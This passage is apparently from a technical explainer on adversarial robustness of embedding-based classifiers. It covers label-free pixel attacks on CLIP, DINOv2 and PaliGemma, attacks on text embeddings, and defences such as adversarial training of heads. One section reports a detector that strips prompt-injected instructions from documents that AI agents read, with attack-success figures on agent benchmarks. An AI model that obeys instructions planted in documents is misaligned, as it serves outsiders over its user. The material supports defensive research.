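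Step 2 is essential when the attack pushes the features away from those of the clean image. At the clean image the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and a sign step changes nothing. Cosine similarity has the same problem because it starts at its maximum.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) overlook this in their written procedures for FGSM and BIM in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*. Both procedures start from the unmodified image, so in exact arithmetic they would return it unchanged. The paper still reports that the accuracy of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on the TextCaps dataset fell from 52% to 39% under FGSM and to 42% under BIM. Rounding errors or an unstated random start could explain this. Accuracy fell to 19% under PGD, which does start at a random point.

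A label-free attack can also waste its budget. In the two-layer example with ε = 0.1, four different sign patterns move the embedding by the maximum distance of 1.02:

| Change in the features | Score after the attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −1.0 | −0.2 | flipped |
| −1.0, +0.2 | 0.2 | unchanged |
| +1.0, −0.2 | 1.8 | unchanged |
| +0.2, +1.0 | 2.2 | unchanged |

Without the head, the attacker can't tell which of the four will succeed. This disadvantage is usually smaller when there are many classes, because a long move in almost any direction brings the embedding closer to some wrong class.

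### Results on vision and vision-language encoders

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage label-free attacks do. They minimised cosine similarity after subtracting the average embedding, because some encoders produce embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two opposite vectors.

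The attack used 50 steps with an L∞ limit of 8/255. In most tests, the root mean square change was fixed at 1% of the pixel range, about 2.5 levels. The attacked images were then rounded to whole levels, saved as PNG files and reloaded, so the results apply to an attacker who can only supply a file.

One target was a small version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. It produces a summary vector for the whole image and a vector for each patch. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained separate heads to classify images and to outline the objects in them.

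| Attack on DINOv2 | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Label-free, on the summary vector | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Label-free, on the patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Aimed at the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Aimed at the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The label-free attack on the patch vectors reduced performance on each task nearly as much as an attack designed for that task. Ordinary image processing had very little effect, with classification accuracy at 95.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 94.5% after strong blurring.

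CLIP can classify images without a trained head by comparing the image embedding with the embedding of each class name. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, the label-free attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. The share of images with the correct class among CLIP's top five choices fell from 83.39% to 0.21%.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images by passing the output of an image encoder, SigLIP, to a language model. The attack used only SigLIP. CIDEr, in the last column, scores how closely captions match those written by people.

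| Root mean square pixel change | Number questions | Yes/no questions | Other questions | Captions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 95.9% | 76.9% | 131.4 |
| 1.4 levels | 50.6% | 83.4% | 53.4% | 33.0 |
| 2.5 levels | 38.7% | 76.0% | 41.6% | 16.4 |
| 4.5 levels | 25.6% | 67.5% | 28.5% | 3.6 |

The attack reduces accuracy least on yes/no questions, partly because guessing gets about half of them right. Even the smallest change tested reduced the caption score by three quarters.

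### CLIP with a small classifier

Pulfer and colleagues fixed the perturbation size in advance, so their results don't show how small a successful change can be. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this for a frozen CLIP encoder followed by a small neural-network classifier, in their experiment on reduced photographs. The figures are again the mean squared error (MSE) sufficient to fool the system on 90% of the images.

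| Dataset and training | MSE at 64 pixels per side, in millionths | MSE at 400 pixels per side, in millionths | Root mean square change in 8-bit levels, 64 → 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, ordinary | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.34 → 0.11 |
| VegSeed, adversarial | 4.54 | 0.799 | 0.54 → 0.23 |
| Food-30, ordinary | 3.99 | 0.612 | 0.51 → 0.20 |
| Food-30, adversarial | 6.58 | 1.33 | 0.65 → 0.29 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary | 1.29 | 0.0494 | 0.29 → 0.06 |
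| ResynthDB, adversarial | 25.5 | 0.976 | 1.29 → 0.25 |

On VegSeed, a dataset of seed photographs, the undefended system at 400 pixels per side failed after a typical pixel change of about a tenth of a level. The mean squared error needed to make it fail was about a thirteenth of that needed for the most fragile undefended convolutional network at the same image size. The system's short embedding therefore gave it no protection against pixel attacks.

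The benefit of adversarial training depended on the dataset. On Food-30, it multiplied the required MSE by 1.6 at 64 pixels and 2.2 at 400, far less than for ResNet-50. The paper describes the CLIP encoder as frozen, so the training presumably changed only the classifier. A classifier can't change J, but it can reduce ‖Jᵀw‖₁ by relying less on the features that the encoder amplifies most. On ResynthDB, the dataset of AI-generated images, adversarial training raised the required MSE about 20-fold at both sizes, so the choice of features can still matter a lot.

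The paper doesn't mention rounding the attacked images to 8 bits. If the original pixels were at whole 8-bit levels and the changes on VegSeed at 400 pixels were Gaussian, rounding would remove all but about one of the 480,000 changes. At 64 pixels, about one in seven would remain. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could fool the system with an ordinary image file that differs so little from the original.

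Comparing sizes is also less direct than for the convolutional networks, because the researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 before encoding, so CLIP always received 150,528 numbers. They don't say whether they measured the MSE before or after resizing. If they measured it afterwards, the number of coordinates never changed, and the fall must come from the added detail or from differences between the trained classifiers.

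If they measured it before resizing, part of the fall may be because small images can't hold fine detail. An image 64 pixels wide can hold at most 32 light-dark cycles across its width. This is roughly the coarsest range of patterns that Nie and colleagues tested, and CLIP responded least to that range. Larger images let the attacker use finer patterns, which move the embedding more.

This explanation works less well above 224 pixels, because when resizing averages neighbouring pixels, having more of them doesn't reduce how much each one must change. Yet between 256 and 400 pixels, the MSE for the undefended systems still fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6.

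### Embeddings that no input produces

Amplification can also be less than one. This happens in the earlier head with weights of 10 and −9 if both features are copies of the image's average brightness. An attacker who edits the features can shift the score by 19ε, but one who edits the pixels moves both copies together and can shift it by only ε. The amplification is 1/19, so a feature-space test overstates the system's fragility to pixel edits by a factor of 19.

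A perturbed embedding is realisable if some permitted input produces it. An embedding can be unrealisable even if every feature is within its usual range or the vector has been rescaled to length 1. For example, if two features both record brightness, a perturbation could give them different values that are each within range, but no input would produce that combination. For images, an evaluator can search for a matching input with the label-free attack that pulls the embedding towards a chosen value. The embedding is realisable if the search finds a match within the pixel budget, but a failed search is inconclusive because it may have stopped too early.

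Another check is to compare the size of the feature change with changes that real images produce. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far nine ordinary edits, including JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, move the unit-length embeddings of six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. The edits often moved the embeddings substantially, and one kind of blurring lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. If the feature budget is much smaller than these movements, the perturbation's size is plausible, but its direction may still be one that no image can produce.

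The problem is worse for text because words can't change by a small amount. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so their embeddings are separate points, and a small region around one may contain no others. An attacker who perturbs an embedding then has to find a text whose own embedding is close enough to the perturbed one.

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, tried this on news items in four categories. They applied FGSM with ε = 0.05 to a 512-dimensional embedding and used a trained decoder to turn the result back into text. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier assigned the original category to the text decoded from the clean embedding and a different category to the text decoded from the perturbed one.

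| Original category | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| World | 15.2% |
| Sport | 28.4% |
| Business | 25.4% |
| Science and technology | 33.0% |

Even these rates overstate the success of small edits to the original text. Without any attack, the decoder turned a report about American cyclists at the Athens Olympics into one about Indian cricket, preserving the category but almost nothing else. Sooksatra and colleagues don't report how often the perturbed embeddings would have fooled a classifier that read them directly, so we can't tell how many successful feature attacks stopped working after conversion to text.

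### Who can change an embedding

Whether an attacker can change the embedding directly depends on how the system stores and transmits it.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can change | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads an image file | Pixels, in whole levels | Attack through the encoder, then save and reload the image |
| Supplies decoded pixel values to the model | Pixels, by any fraction of a level | Attack through the encoder without rounding |
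| Submits text | Words and characters | Search among valid texts |
| Intercepts features sent from a phone to a server | The features in transit | Feature-space attack |
| Can edit a database of stored embeddings | The stored vectors | Feature-space attack |
| Supplies precomputed features to another organisation | The shared vectors | Feature-space attack |

Someone who only uses a website or app normally belongs in the first or third row. If the service computes the embedding on its own machines and passes it straight to the head, the user cannot set its coordinates. A feature-space result then describes the head's sensitivity, not an attack the user could carry out. Encrypting and authenticating the connection also keeps outsiders from altering features in transit, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the phone.

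An attacker who can write embeddings often has no reason to make a small change. They could replace the vector with the embedding of a real input from another class, which will usually produce the answer they want. A small ε matters only if something limits the change, such as a check that compares the stored vector with a newly computed one. In that case, ε should be based on how large a change the check would miss.

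Keeping the head private offers limited protection when the encoder is public. Pulfer and colleagues created attacks on three public encoders and tested the attacks on versions that had been trained further. Accuracy was between 10.4% and 15.6% after training with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After further training of all the weights, accuracy under the same attacks was between 84.5% and 92.4%. These figures apply to an attacker who has only the public weights, and they are weak evidence of how well the retrained encoders would withstand a direct attack.

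## What defends a system that classifies embeddings

An attacker who edits the embedding needs a step of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ to change a linear head's decision, and one who edits the pixels needs about |f(x)| / ‖Jᵀw‖₁. A defence can increase the margin |f(x)|, reduce the norm in the denominator, or prevent the attacker from changing some coordinates. Reducing one norm doesn't necessarily reduce the other, so a defence that works against feature edits may do little against pixel edits.

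### Training the head on perturbed features

Adversarial training of a head perturbs the training embeddings against the current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed embeddings and their original labels. With a linear head and two classes, there is no need to search for the perturbation, because the worst one always shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to write adversarial training of a logistic classifier as a single formula. For a label y of +1 or −1, training minimises the average of

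ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y·f(x))).

If each feature has its own limit εᵢ, the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ| replaces ε‖w‖₁.

The formula makes the head rely less on features that an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose three features have class means of ±1, ±0.3 and ±0.1, and the head gives each a weight of 1. A typical input has a margin of 1.4, which an attack with ε = 0.2 reduces to 0.8. Setting the third weight to 0 lowers the ordinary margin to 1.3 but raises the margin after the attack to 0.9. It also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs if the third feature was a reliable cue, as it would be if it hardly varied within a class.

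L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, resembles adversarial training but is harsher. In adversarial training, the penalty on the weights fades once the margins are large. If ε‖w‖₁ is 1, the attack adds 0.08 to the loss at a margin of 3 and 0.0006 at a margin of 8. The weight decay penalty is the same at any margin. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks successfully with adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, whereas an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

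They also found that perturbing the final hidden layer led to underfitting. The next layer is linear and can only reweight the features, so its output can't stay constant around each training point and still differ between points. A head with its own hidden layer has more freedom to resist perturbations.

### Why the encoder should be frozen

If the encoder is trained along with the head, it can weaken the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by making the embeddings larger. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in the hidden-layer experiments described earlier, where activations grew very large. This growth lowers the loss on perturbed examples but doesn't make the head more robust relative to the spread of its features.

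Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the hidden activations instead of adding to them, since enlarging the activations doesn't change the effect of a rotation. Training then worked, but rotation improved the network less than perturbing the input did.

Freezing the encoder solves the problem more simply. The features keep their scale, so ε remains the same fraction of their spread throughout training. A head with hidden layers can still enlarge its own activations, but this also enlarges the perturbation, which enters before those layers. If the encoder must be trained, the developer can rescale its output to a fixed length or recompute ε from the features' current spread.

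### A detector trained on perturbed features

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* tests this approach with a frozen encoder. Its detector protects AI agents (language models that carry out tasks for a user) from instructions that outsiders plant in the documents the agents read. The detector classifies each sentence and removes any it labels malicious before the agent reads the document.

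The encoder represents a piece of text as 1,024 numbers. For each sentence, the detector uses two such blocks: the embedding of the sentence alone, and the change in the embedding of the user's request and the whole document when the sentence is included. A head with two hidden layers reads the combined 2,048 numbers. After ordinary training, the researchers hardened the head as follows:

1. Compute the mean absolute value of each block over the 24,665 training sentences, and set the block's radius ε to 25% of it.
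2. Take the features of a malicious sentence and add a random amount between −ε and ε to each coordinate.
3. Compute the gradient of the head's loss at that point and move each coordinate by 1.25ε along the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the total change in each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Update the head on the perturbed features, still labelled malicious, together with the original data.

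A step of 1.25ε partly makes up for random starts in the wrong direction. It brings five eighths of the coordinates to the limit, and the average change along the gradient's sign is 0.86ε. A step of ε would bring only half of them to the limit, and the average change would be 0.75ε.

For comparison, the researchers trained other heads on text that a language model had paraphrased. They requested up to 21 rewrites of each malicious instruction, inserted them into the original documents and computed the features. These always correspond to real text, unlike perturbed features, but producing them requires many calls to a language model and to the encoder. In both methods, a parameter α sets the weight of the adversarial examples in the loss.

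The table shows results on two agent benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attacks were adapted to each defence, and "tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, successful attacks | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Detector without hardening | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
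| Perturbed features, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Perturbed features, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The detector itself provides most of the protection. On AgentDojo, hardening with α = 0.01 roughly halves the remaining successful attacks. Perturbed features do almost as well as paraphrases, even though many of the perturbed vectors may not correspond to any possible sentence. Only hardening with paraphrases reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. The paper calls the drawback modest, but the agent completed over a quarter fewer tasks than with the unhardened detector. On AgentDyn, the agent with the lowest attack rates completes almost no tasks.

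Results for smaller values of α are mixed. With α = 0.005, perturbed features lowered the AgentDojo attack rate from 8.0% to 6.6% without reducing the share of completed tasks. That drop of about 1.4 points exceeds the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.0 point without hardening and 0.4 points with it. On AgentDyn, however, even with α = 0.001, completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 27.3% and successful attacks rose from 8.6% to 10.7%.

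Hardening may not have caused that fall. When the researchers raised the unhardened detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, so that it removed fewer sentences, the agent completed only 23.3% of AgentDyn tasks. Removing less text should not have made the agent less useful, so the 36.7% figure may be unusually high, though the paper reports a standard deviation of only about 2 points across four training runs.

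The best α also depends on the application. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, training on paraphrases with α = 0.05 reduced successful attacks from 5.6% to zero, and the agent still completed 56% of its tasks. In AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, training on perturbed features with the same α reduced successful attacks from 8.3% to 4.3%, but completed tasks fell from 50% to 16%.

### A fixed epsilon in a phishing detector

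*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) also trains a text classifier on perturbed embeddings, but with a fixed ε of 0.01 instead of one based on the features' scale. The classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model, and its embeddings are trained along with everything else, so they can grow. The perturbation follows the normalised gradient (FGM), so 0.01 limits the L2 length of the whole change. Spread evenly over an email of 256 tokens with 768 numbers each, that is about 0.00002 per number. A sign step with ε = 0.01 would be 443 times as long.

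To test robustness, the study corrupted random characters in the emails, for example by replacing "o" with "0".

| Training | No corruption | 10% of characters corrupted | 20% of characters corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 98.0% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted characters | 97.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Training on perturbed embeddings alone helped only slightly. At 20% corruption, the resulting model was no more accurate than a classifier that labels every email legitimate, which would be right about 60.7% of the time. One likely reason is that a misspelling can split a word into different tokens, which moves the embeddings much farther than a perturbation of length 0.01. Training on corrupted characters exposed the model to those larger changes.

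The test favours training on corrupted characters because it used the same kind of corruption. No attacker chose the changes, so the 93.2% doesn't measure how well the detector would withstand an attack.

### Training against changes to the pixels

A head trained on perturbed features may still be fragile when an attacker changes the pixels. In the earlier two-layer example, the encoder turned four pixels into two features, and the head had weights (1, 1). A head with weights (2, 0) and a constant of −2.2 also gives the example image a score of 1.0.

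| Head weights | Smallest feature step | L1 norm of the pixel gradient | Smallest pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 12 | 0.083 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 20 | 0.05 |

Both heads tolerate the same change to their features, but the second fails after a smaller change to the pixels. Feature-space training does not favor the first head. The attack used in training has to start at the pixels to account for the encoder's amplification.

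Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast version of adversarial training in 2014. They averaged the loss on each ordinary image with the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the weights changed. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. They tested the network with the same single-step method they had used in training, so the result is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

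Later work found that when a network is trained from scratch on FGSM examples, its resistance to PGD can suddenly collapse to almost nothing, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The earlier one-coordinate classifier shows how a model can withstand the training attack and still be vulnerable. The FGSM step jumps over the region where the classifier gives wrong answers, so training on that example would do little to correct those errors. A deep network can learn a similarly curved loss, in which a full step fails but a shorter one succeeds.

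One of several remedies is to start from a random point and take a step of 1.25ε, as the detector of malicious instructions does. Another, called GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have different directions. This discourages the curvature that makes a single long step misleading.

### When one-step training is stable

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, tested whether these remedies are needed when the encoder is already robust. They adapted an adversarially trained Swin transformer to Caltech256, a set of object photographs, either by updating the whole network or by freezing the encoder and training only a linear head (linear probing). In both cases, the training attack changed the pixels, with the gradient passing through the whole network.

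The table shows how many percentage points lower the network's robust accuracy was after training with FGSM than after training with 7-step PGD. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack, and ε is in 8-bit levels.

| ε | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | – | 3.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Whole network | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 10.0 | both failed | – |

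When only the head was trained, FGSM never caused catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that having fewer trainable weights keeps the model away from the solutions that produce this overfitting. Their explanation fits a frozen encoder, because the head can reweight the encoder's features but can't change how each one curves as the pixels change.

At large ε, the gap arises instead because a single step finds weaker adversarial examples for the head to train on. The 5.9-point gap at ε = 32 is substantial because the FGSM-trained head had only about half the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained one. That implies accuracies of roughly 6% and 12%, so neither head was much use at that ε.

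The usual remedies, a random start and GradAlign, did not improve on plain FGSM in this setting. At ε = 8, robust accuracy averaged over four ways of adapting the network was 53.7% with plain FGSM, 53.3% with a random start and 53.7% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer. In earlier work on networks trained from scratch, the random start had improved robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points and GradAlign by more than 10.

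Pixel-based adversarial training is slow even when only the head is trained. Training the linear head took 0.71 hours without adversarial examples, about 2.3 hours with FGSM, and 11.98 hours with PGD. Most of the time goes into passing gradients through the encoder to create the adversarial images. Feature-space training avoids this step because it can store each embedding once and pass gradients through the head alone.

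A linear head also worked well on the robust encoder. With FGSM at ε = 8, it reached an ordinary accuracy of 86.7% and a robust accuracy of 52.2%, while updating the whole network gave 77.9% and 50.1%. Small trainable layers added inside the encoder reached 86.9% and 56.9%. These are the best results over 40 passes through the training data, measured with a fairly short PGD attack, so a stricter evaluation would probably give lower figures.

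The results don't carry over to ordinary encoders. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues adversarially trained a new head on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, the mean squared error required for a successful attack rose about 20-fold on one dataset but only about twofold on another. If the encoder amplifies every useful feature, a new head can't do much to counter that amplification.

### Making a shared encoder robust

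Retraining an encoder for one task can disrupt other heads that use it. A label-free attack offers a way around this. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the one in training. For each image, the attack looks for the pixel change δ that maximises

‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

and training adjusts φ to make this distance small. The target is the original embedding of the unmodified image, so existing heads should continue to receive roughly the vectors they were trained on. The fixed target also prevents a trivial solution. If training only compared φ(x + δ) with φ(x), the encoder could reduce the distance to zero by giving every image the same embedding.

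A linear head keeps its answer whenever its margin exceeds r‖w‖₂, where r is the largest L2 distance an attack can move the embedding. The 768-feature head from the earlier budget example has weights with an L2 norm of about 2.8 and margins between 0.2 and 0.4, so it would tolerate movements of 0.07 to 0.14 from the embedding where the margin was measured. Running an attack can't prove that r is below such a value, because a stronger search may find a larger movement.

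### Penalising input gradients

Instead of creating adversarial examples, training can penalise the gradients that make them effective. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this is the same as FGSM training when ε is small. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, the loss after an FGSM step is approximately L(x) + ε‖g‖₁. Averaging the losses before and after the step gives

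½ · L(x) + ½ · (L(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖₁.

Training on equal shares of ordinary and FGSM examples amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of ε/2 times the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For L2 perturbations, the penalty uses the L2 norm. Drucker and LeCun proposed that method in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

To first order, FGSM training and a gradient penalty update the weights in the same way. FGSM training treats the perturbation as fixed during each update, while the penalty accounts for how the gradient depends on the weights. This difference doesn't affect the first-order update, because a slight change in a nonzero gradient coordinate doesn't change its sign.

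Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with training on adversarial examples, using small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 levels. At matching strengths, the two methods gave almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Training with 7-step PGD gave a similar trade-off, as did penalising the gradient's L2 norm instead of its L1 norm. The two norms were nearly proportional across these networks, so reducing one also reduced the other.

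The match gets worse as the perturbation grows, which a logistic classifier with a margin of 1 shows.

| Shift in the score from the attack | Average loss before and after the attack | Loss plus gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.72 |

At the larger shift, the penalty accounts for less than half of the rise in the average loss.

A gradient penalty also works poorly on confident models, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as confidence grows. Suppose the classifier's weights have an L1 norm of 5 and its decision flips at ε = 0.2. Multiplying its weights and constant by ten doesn't change that threshold, but it cuts the penalty at ε = 0.3 from 0.20 to 0.0003. Training on adversarial examples avoids this problem, because the same scaling raises the loss after the attack from 0.97 to 5.0. A developer who uses a gradient penalty should therefore check the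 result with an attack on the scores, such as one that uses the DLR loss.

With a frozen encoder, the developer also has to choose which gradient to penalise. Penalising the gradient with respect to the embedding limits ‖w‖₁ and protects against feature edits. Penalising the gradient with respect to the pixels limits ‖Jᵀw‖₁ and protects against pixel edits, but requires backpropagating through the encoder. The pixel penalty has also worked at larger scale, on the ImageNet Swin Transformer described earlier.

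### Reducing the number of coordinates

Under the square-root law, a classifier with 3,072 inputs tolerates a step seven times as large as one with 150,528. This suggests shrinking the input before classifying it, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. But an attacker who acts before the reduction can still change all the original coordinates, so whether the defence helps depends on what the reduction discards.

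The table compares five ways of handling a 224 by 224 colour image before it reaches the idealised classifier with random weights. For each, it gives the step that an attacker on the original pixels needs to push an input across the boundary from one standard deviation away. Each reduction leaves 3,072 numbers.

| Reduction | Required step, as a share of a pixel's spread |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
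| Keep 3,072 pixel values and ignore the rest | 2.3% |
| Average blocks of 49 identical pixels | 2.3% |
| Average blocks of 49 independent pixels | 0.3% |
| Project onto 3,072 random directions, with independent pixels | 0.3% |

Ignoring some pixels helps because an attacker gains nothing by changing them. A random projection doesn't help, because each output mixes all the pixels and a sign step can move every output a long way. Averaging blocks of independent pixels doesn't help either, because it shrinks the ordinary variation in the input but not the attack, which pushes all the pixels in a block in the same direction. Averaging does help if the pixels in a block always agree, because it loses no information and stops the attacker from exploiting differences between them.

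PCA can achieve the full gain if the retained directions contain all of the data's variance, spread evenly among them. It then removes only directions in which the data don't vary, which are the ones an attack exploits when the boundary is tilted. In the earlier two-dimensional example of a tilted boundary, dropping the direction with almost no variance would increase the distance to the boundary from 0.16 to 1. On real images, PCA achieves only part of the gain, because the discarded directions often contain some useful detail, and losing it can shrink the margins.

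Downsampling photographs has this drawback, which may be why it was a poor substitute for adversarial training in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment.

*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* applies the idea inside the network. During training, one penalty pushes the features towards a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, and a second keeps their length near 1. Without the second, the network reduced the first penalty by shrinking its features almost to zero, the reverse of the growth that Goodfellow and colleagues saw. The method compresses features well enough that one model lost only 6% in accuracy with a five-number embedding.

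Its robustness results need more caution. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Unlike a black-box attack, a direct attack uses the model's own gradients.

| Network and attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| Low-rank, direct | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| Low-rank, black-box | 56.8% | 20.6% |

An attacker with full access can always use the black-box examples, so the low-rank network's true robust accuracy at 20/255 is at most 20.6%. The direct attack left it at 76.6%, probably because the model's gradients had become uninformative, the same failure Croce and Hein later found in other defences. The attack also seems to have been weak in general, since it left even the ordinary network with 31.0% accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced a comparable undefended network to zero.

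The ResNet-18 results are more believable because the direct attack at 20/255 did more damage than the black-box one, as expected. The low-rank penalty on the final features raised accuracy under direct attack at 8/255 from 26.7% to 31.3%, and a second penalty at an earlier layer raised it to 37.6%. The gain is modest, and the attack used to measure it may have missed many failures.

If an attacker edits stored embeddings, it also matters whether the system reduces them before or after storing them. The attacker can change all 2,048 features if the system stores them and reduces them to 100 just before the head, but only 100 if it stores only the reduced vector.

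### Limiting which coordinates an outsider can change

Some systems combine data from an outsider with data the outsider can't change. A fraud detector, for example, might use an uploaded document and the company's own account records. By the subspace law, an attacker who controls a tenth of the coordinates needs about ten times as large an L∞ step as one who controls them all. Protecting only a few coordinates helps much less. If a head takes 768 features from the uploaded document and 32 from protected records, all with similar weights, the required step rises by only 4%.

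For a linear head, the developer can also rule out some attacks completely. An attacker can shift the score by at most the sum, over the open features, of each weight's absolute value times the largest possible change in that feature. Suppose the open features must stay between 0 and 1 and their weights have an L1 norm of 1. The attacker can then shift the score by at most 1, so any decision with a margin above 1 is safe, even if the attacker replaces every open feature. This guarantee holds only if the system enforces the range. Capping those weights during training would extend the guarantee to more inputs, but the classifier would use less of the information in the open features.

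Restricting what an outsider can change in the raw input doesn't restrict the features in the same way. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, an outsider can add sentences to a document but can't change the user's request or the original sentences. An added sentence can still affect all 2,048 of its features, because the encoder mixes the text together.

The protected text may still help the detector judge whether a sentence belongs. When the researchers left out the user's request, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 28.3%, and the success rate of standard attacks rose from 3.5% to 7.9%. The success rate of adaptive attacks, however, fell slightly, from 8.6% to 7.5%. The task-completion comparison also relies on the 36.7% figure, which may be favourable, and the request made little difference on AgentDojo.

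### Which defence fits which attacker

| What the attacker can change | Main defence | How to set or test it |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings in storage or in transit | Authenticate them or recompute them from the raw input | If small changes could still go unnoticed, train the head on feature perturbations of that size |
| Pixels of an uploaded image | An adversarially trained encoder, with a head trained on pixel attacks | Attack through the encoder with PGD and AutoAttack |
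| Sentences in a document | Train the head on paraphrases, perturbed features or both | Choose α on the application's own tasks, and test with rewritten text |
| Individual characters | Train on similar misspellings | Also test deliberately chosen misspellings |
| A small part of a combined feature vector | Limit the range and total weight of that part | Compare the largest possible shift with the margins |

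Developers who use an encoder they can't retrain have fewer options against pixel attacks. They can train the head on images attacked through the encoder. This may help a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the task can be solved with features the encoder doesn't amplify much. If the task can't be solved that way, replacing the encoder with a robust one is likely to help more than further work on the head.
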